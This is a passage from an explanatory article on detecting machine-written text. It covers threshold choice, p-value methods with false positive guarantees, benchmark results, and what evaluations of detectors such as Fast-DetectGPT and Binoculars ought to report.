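| Binoculars with *kNNProxy* | 0.906 | 0.909 |

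The correction helps, but unevenly. Corrected Binoculars scored at least 0.95 on texts from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama-2, but only 0.68 to 0.76 on texts from Claude Instant. With Claude's text in the store, it had ranked Claude's texts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999.

A badly chosen threshold can greatly lower a detector's F1 score, as the results for uncorrected Fast-DetectGPT show. This detector has no store, so the source model can presumably affect it only through the threshold. On PaLM 2's text, its F1 score was 0.596 with GPT-3.5 as the source and 0.000 with Claude. Fast-DetectGPT tends to score Claude's edited texts below human ones, so a threshold fitted to Claude's texts may be too high for almost any text to reach. These failures also lower the detector's average. The correction raises the average from 0.33 to 0.78 with Claude included as a source and from 0.44 to 0.75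 without it, so most of the gain remains when Claude is excluded.

The table gives F1 scores but not false positive rates, so a school couldn't tell whether the remaining errors are missed machine texts or false accusations.

### Detection with p-values

Another option is to build the threshold into the result. In their 2026 paper on performance guarantees, Zhou and colleagues fine-tune a small Gemma model to separate human from machine text, then compare each new text's score with the scores of $m$ human reference texts:

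$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of reference texts that score higher}}{1 + m}$$

If four of 999 reference texts score higher than an essay, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A user who accepts a 1% false positive rate flags every text with a p-value of 0.01 or less.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the false positive rate approaches the chosen level as the number of reference texts grows. The proof assumes that the human texts to be judged come from the same distribution as the reference texts. It assumes nothing about the machine text, so the guarantee still holds when the target model changes. The guarantee does not cover the detection rate, so the detector could miss all of a new model's text while still flagging the chosen 1% of human texts.

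The method also remains valid after the surrogate is changed or retuned, provided the user scores the reference texts again with the new version, but a change in the human texts can invalidate it. Zhou and colleagues found that scores vary substantially between kinds of human writing, so users of their online tool can choose one of eight categories, such as news, medicine or legislation. If the user doesn't choose, the tool reports the largest of the eight p-values, which reduces false positives but misses more machine text.

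The reference texts all predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, to exclude machine writing. If people's writing has changed since then, perhaps because they have picked up phrases from chatbots, these texts may no longer represent it. They are difficult to replace because it is hard to be sure a recent text is entirely human-written.

At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, the detector flagged between 0% and 2.7% of human texts in each of the eight categories and caught between 83% and 99% of machine texts. The highest false positive rate, 2.7%, was for news. If each category had about 150 human texts, as the reported rates suggest, that is only four texts and could be due to chance.

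RAID is a harder test because its texts come from other sources. The table gives results for 2,000 human texts and 2,000 by GPT-4.

| Nominal false positive rate | Actual false positive rate | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 45.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 78.0% |
| 10% | 12.7% | 90.6% |

The false positive rate held at the two stricter levels but exceeded the 10% level by more than chance would explain. The detector missed more than half of the machine texts at the 1% level, despite an AUROC of 0.954.

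With a limited number of reference texts, the false positive rate also depends on which ones a user happens to have. Janga and Zhan use nearly the same p-value, which keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level on average across all possible reference collections of any given size, but the rate for a particular collection can be higher. In their simulation with a target of 1%, the actual rate usually fell between 0.02% and 3.7% with 100 reference texts, and between 0.5% and 1.8% with 1,000. With fewer than 99 reference texts, no p-value can be as low as 0.01, so the detector can't flag anything at that level.

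A p-value of 0.01 means that about 1% of human essays would score at least as high. It does not mean that there is a 1% chance that a person wrote the essay. In the school example with 30% detection, the detector flags only essays with p-values of 0.01 or less, yet students wrote 23% of the flagged essays.

### What an evaluation should report

A useful result might read like this hypothetical one. Fast-DetectGPT used Llama-2-7B for both sampling and scoring, after the model was fine-tuned on 2,000 responses from a named and dated version of the target. The threshold came from 1,000 student essays. The detector flagged six of 1,000 other student essays (0.6%, 95% confidence interval 0.2% to 1.3%) and 240 of 300 essays by that version of the target (80%, 95% confidence interval 75% to 84%).

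The exact version matters because an update can change the detection rate. The description of the surrogate should cover both the sampling model and the scoring model, since replacing either one changes the scores. The source of the threshold shows whether the researchers fixed it in advance or chose it after seeing the test results.

False positive rates need to be measured separately for each kind of text. Cui and colleagues tested eight kinds, including news, recipes, reviews and poetry, and required the upper confidence limit on the false positive rate to be no more than 1% for each. Fast-DetectGPT flagged only 21 of 7,521 human texts overall (0.3%), but it failed because the limit reached 1.44% in its worst category.

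Confidence intervals show whether a test is large enough to support a claimed rate. To show with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below 1%, a detector must flag none of about 300 human texts, or at most four of 1,000. The interval accounts only for chance in which texts were sampled, and it applies to only one surrogate. Fine-tuning the surrogate again, even on the same target's text, can shift the scores, so each retrained surrogate needs its own threshold and test.
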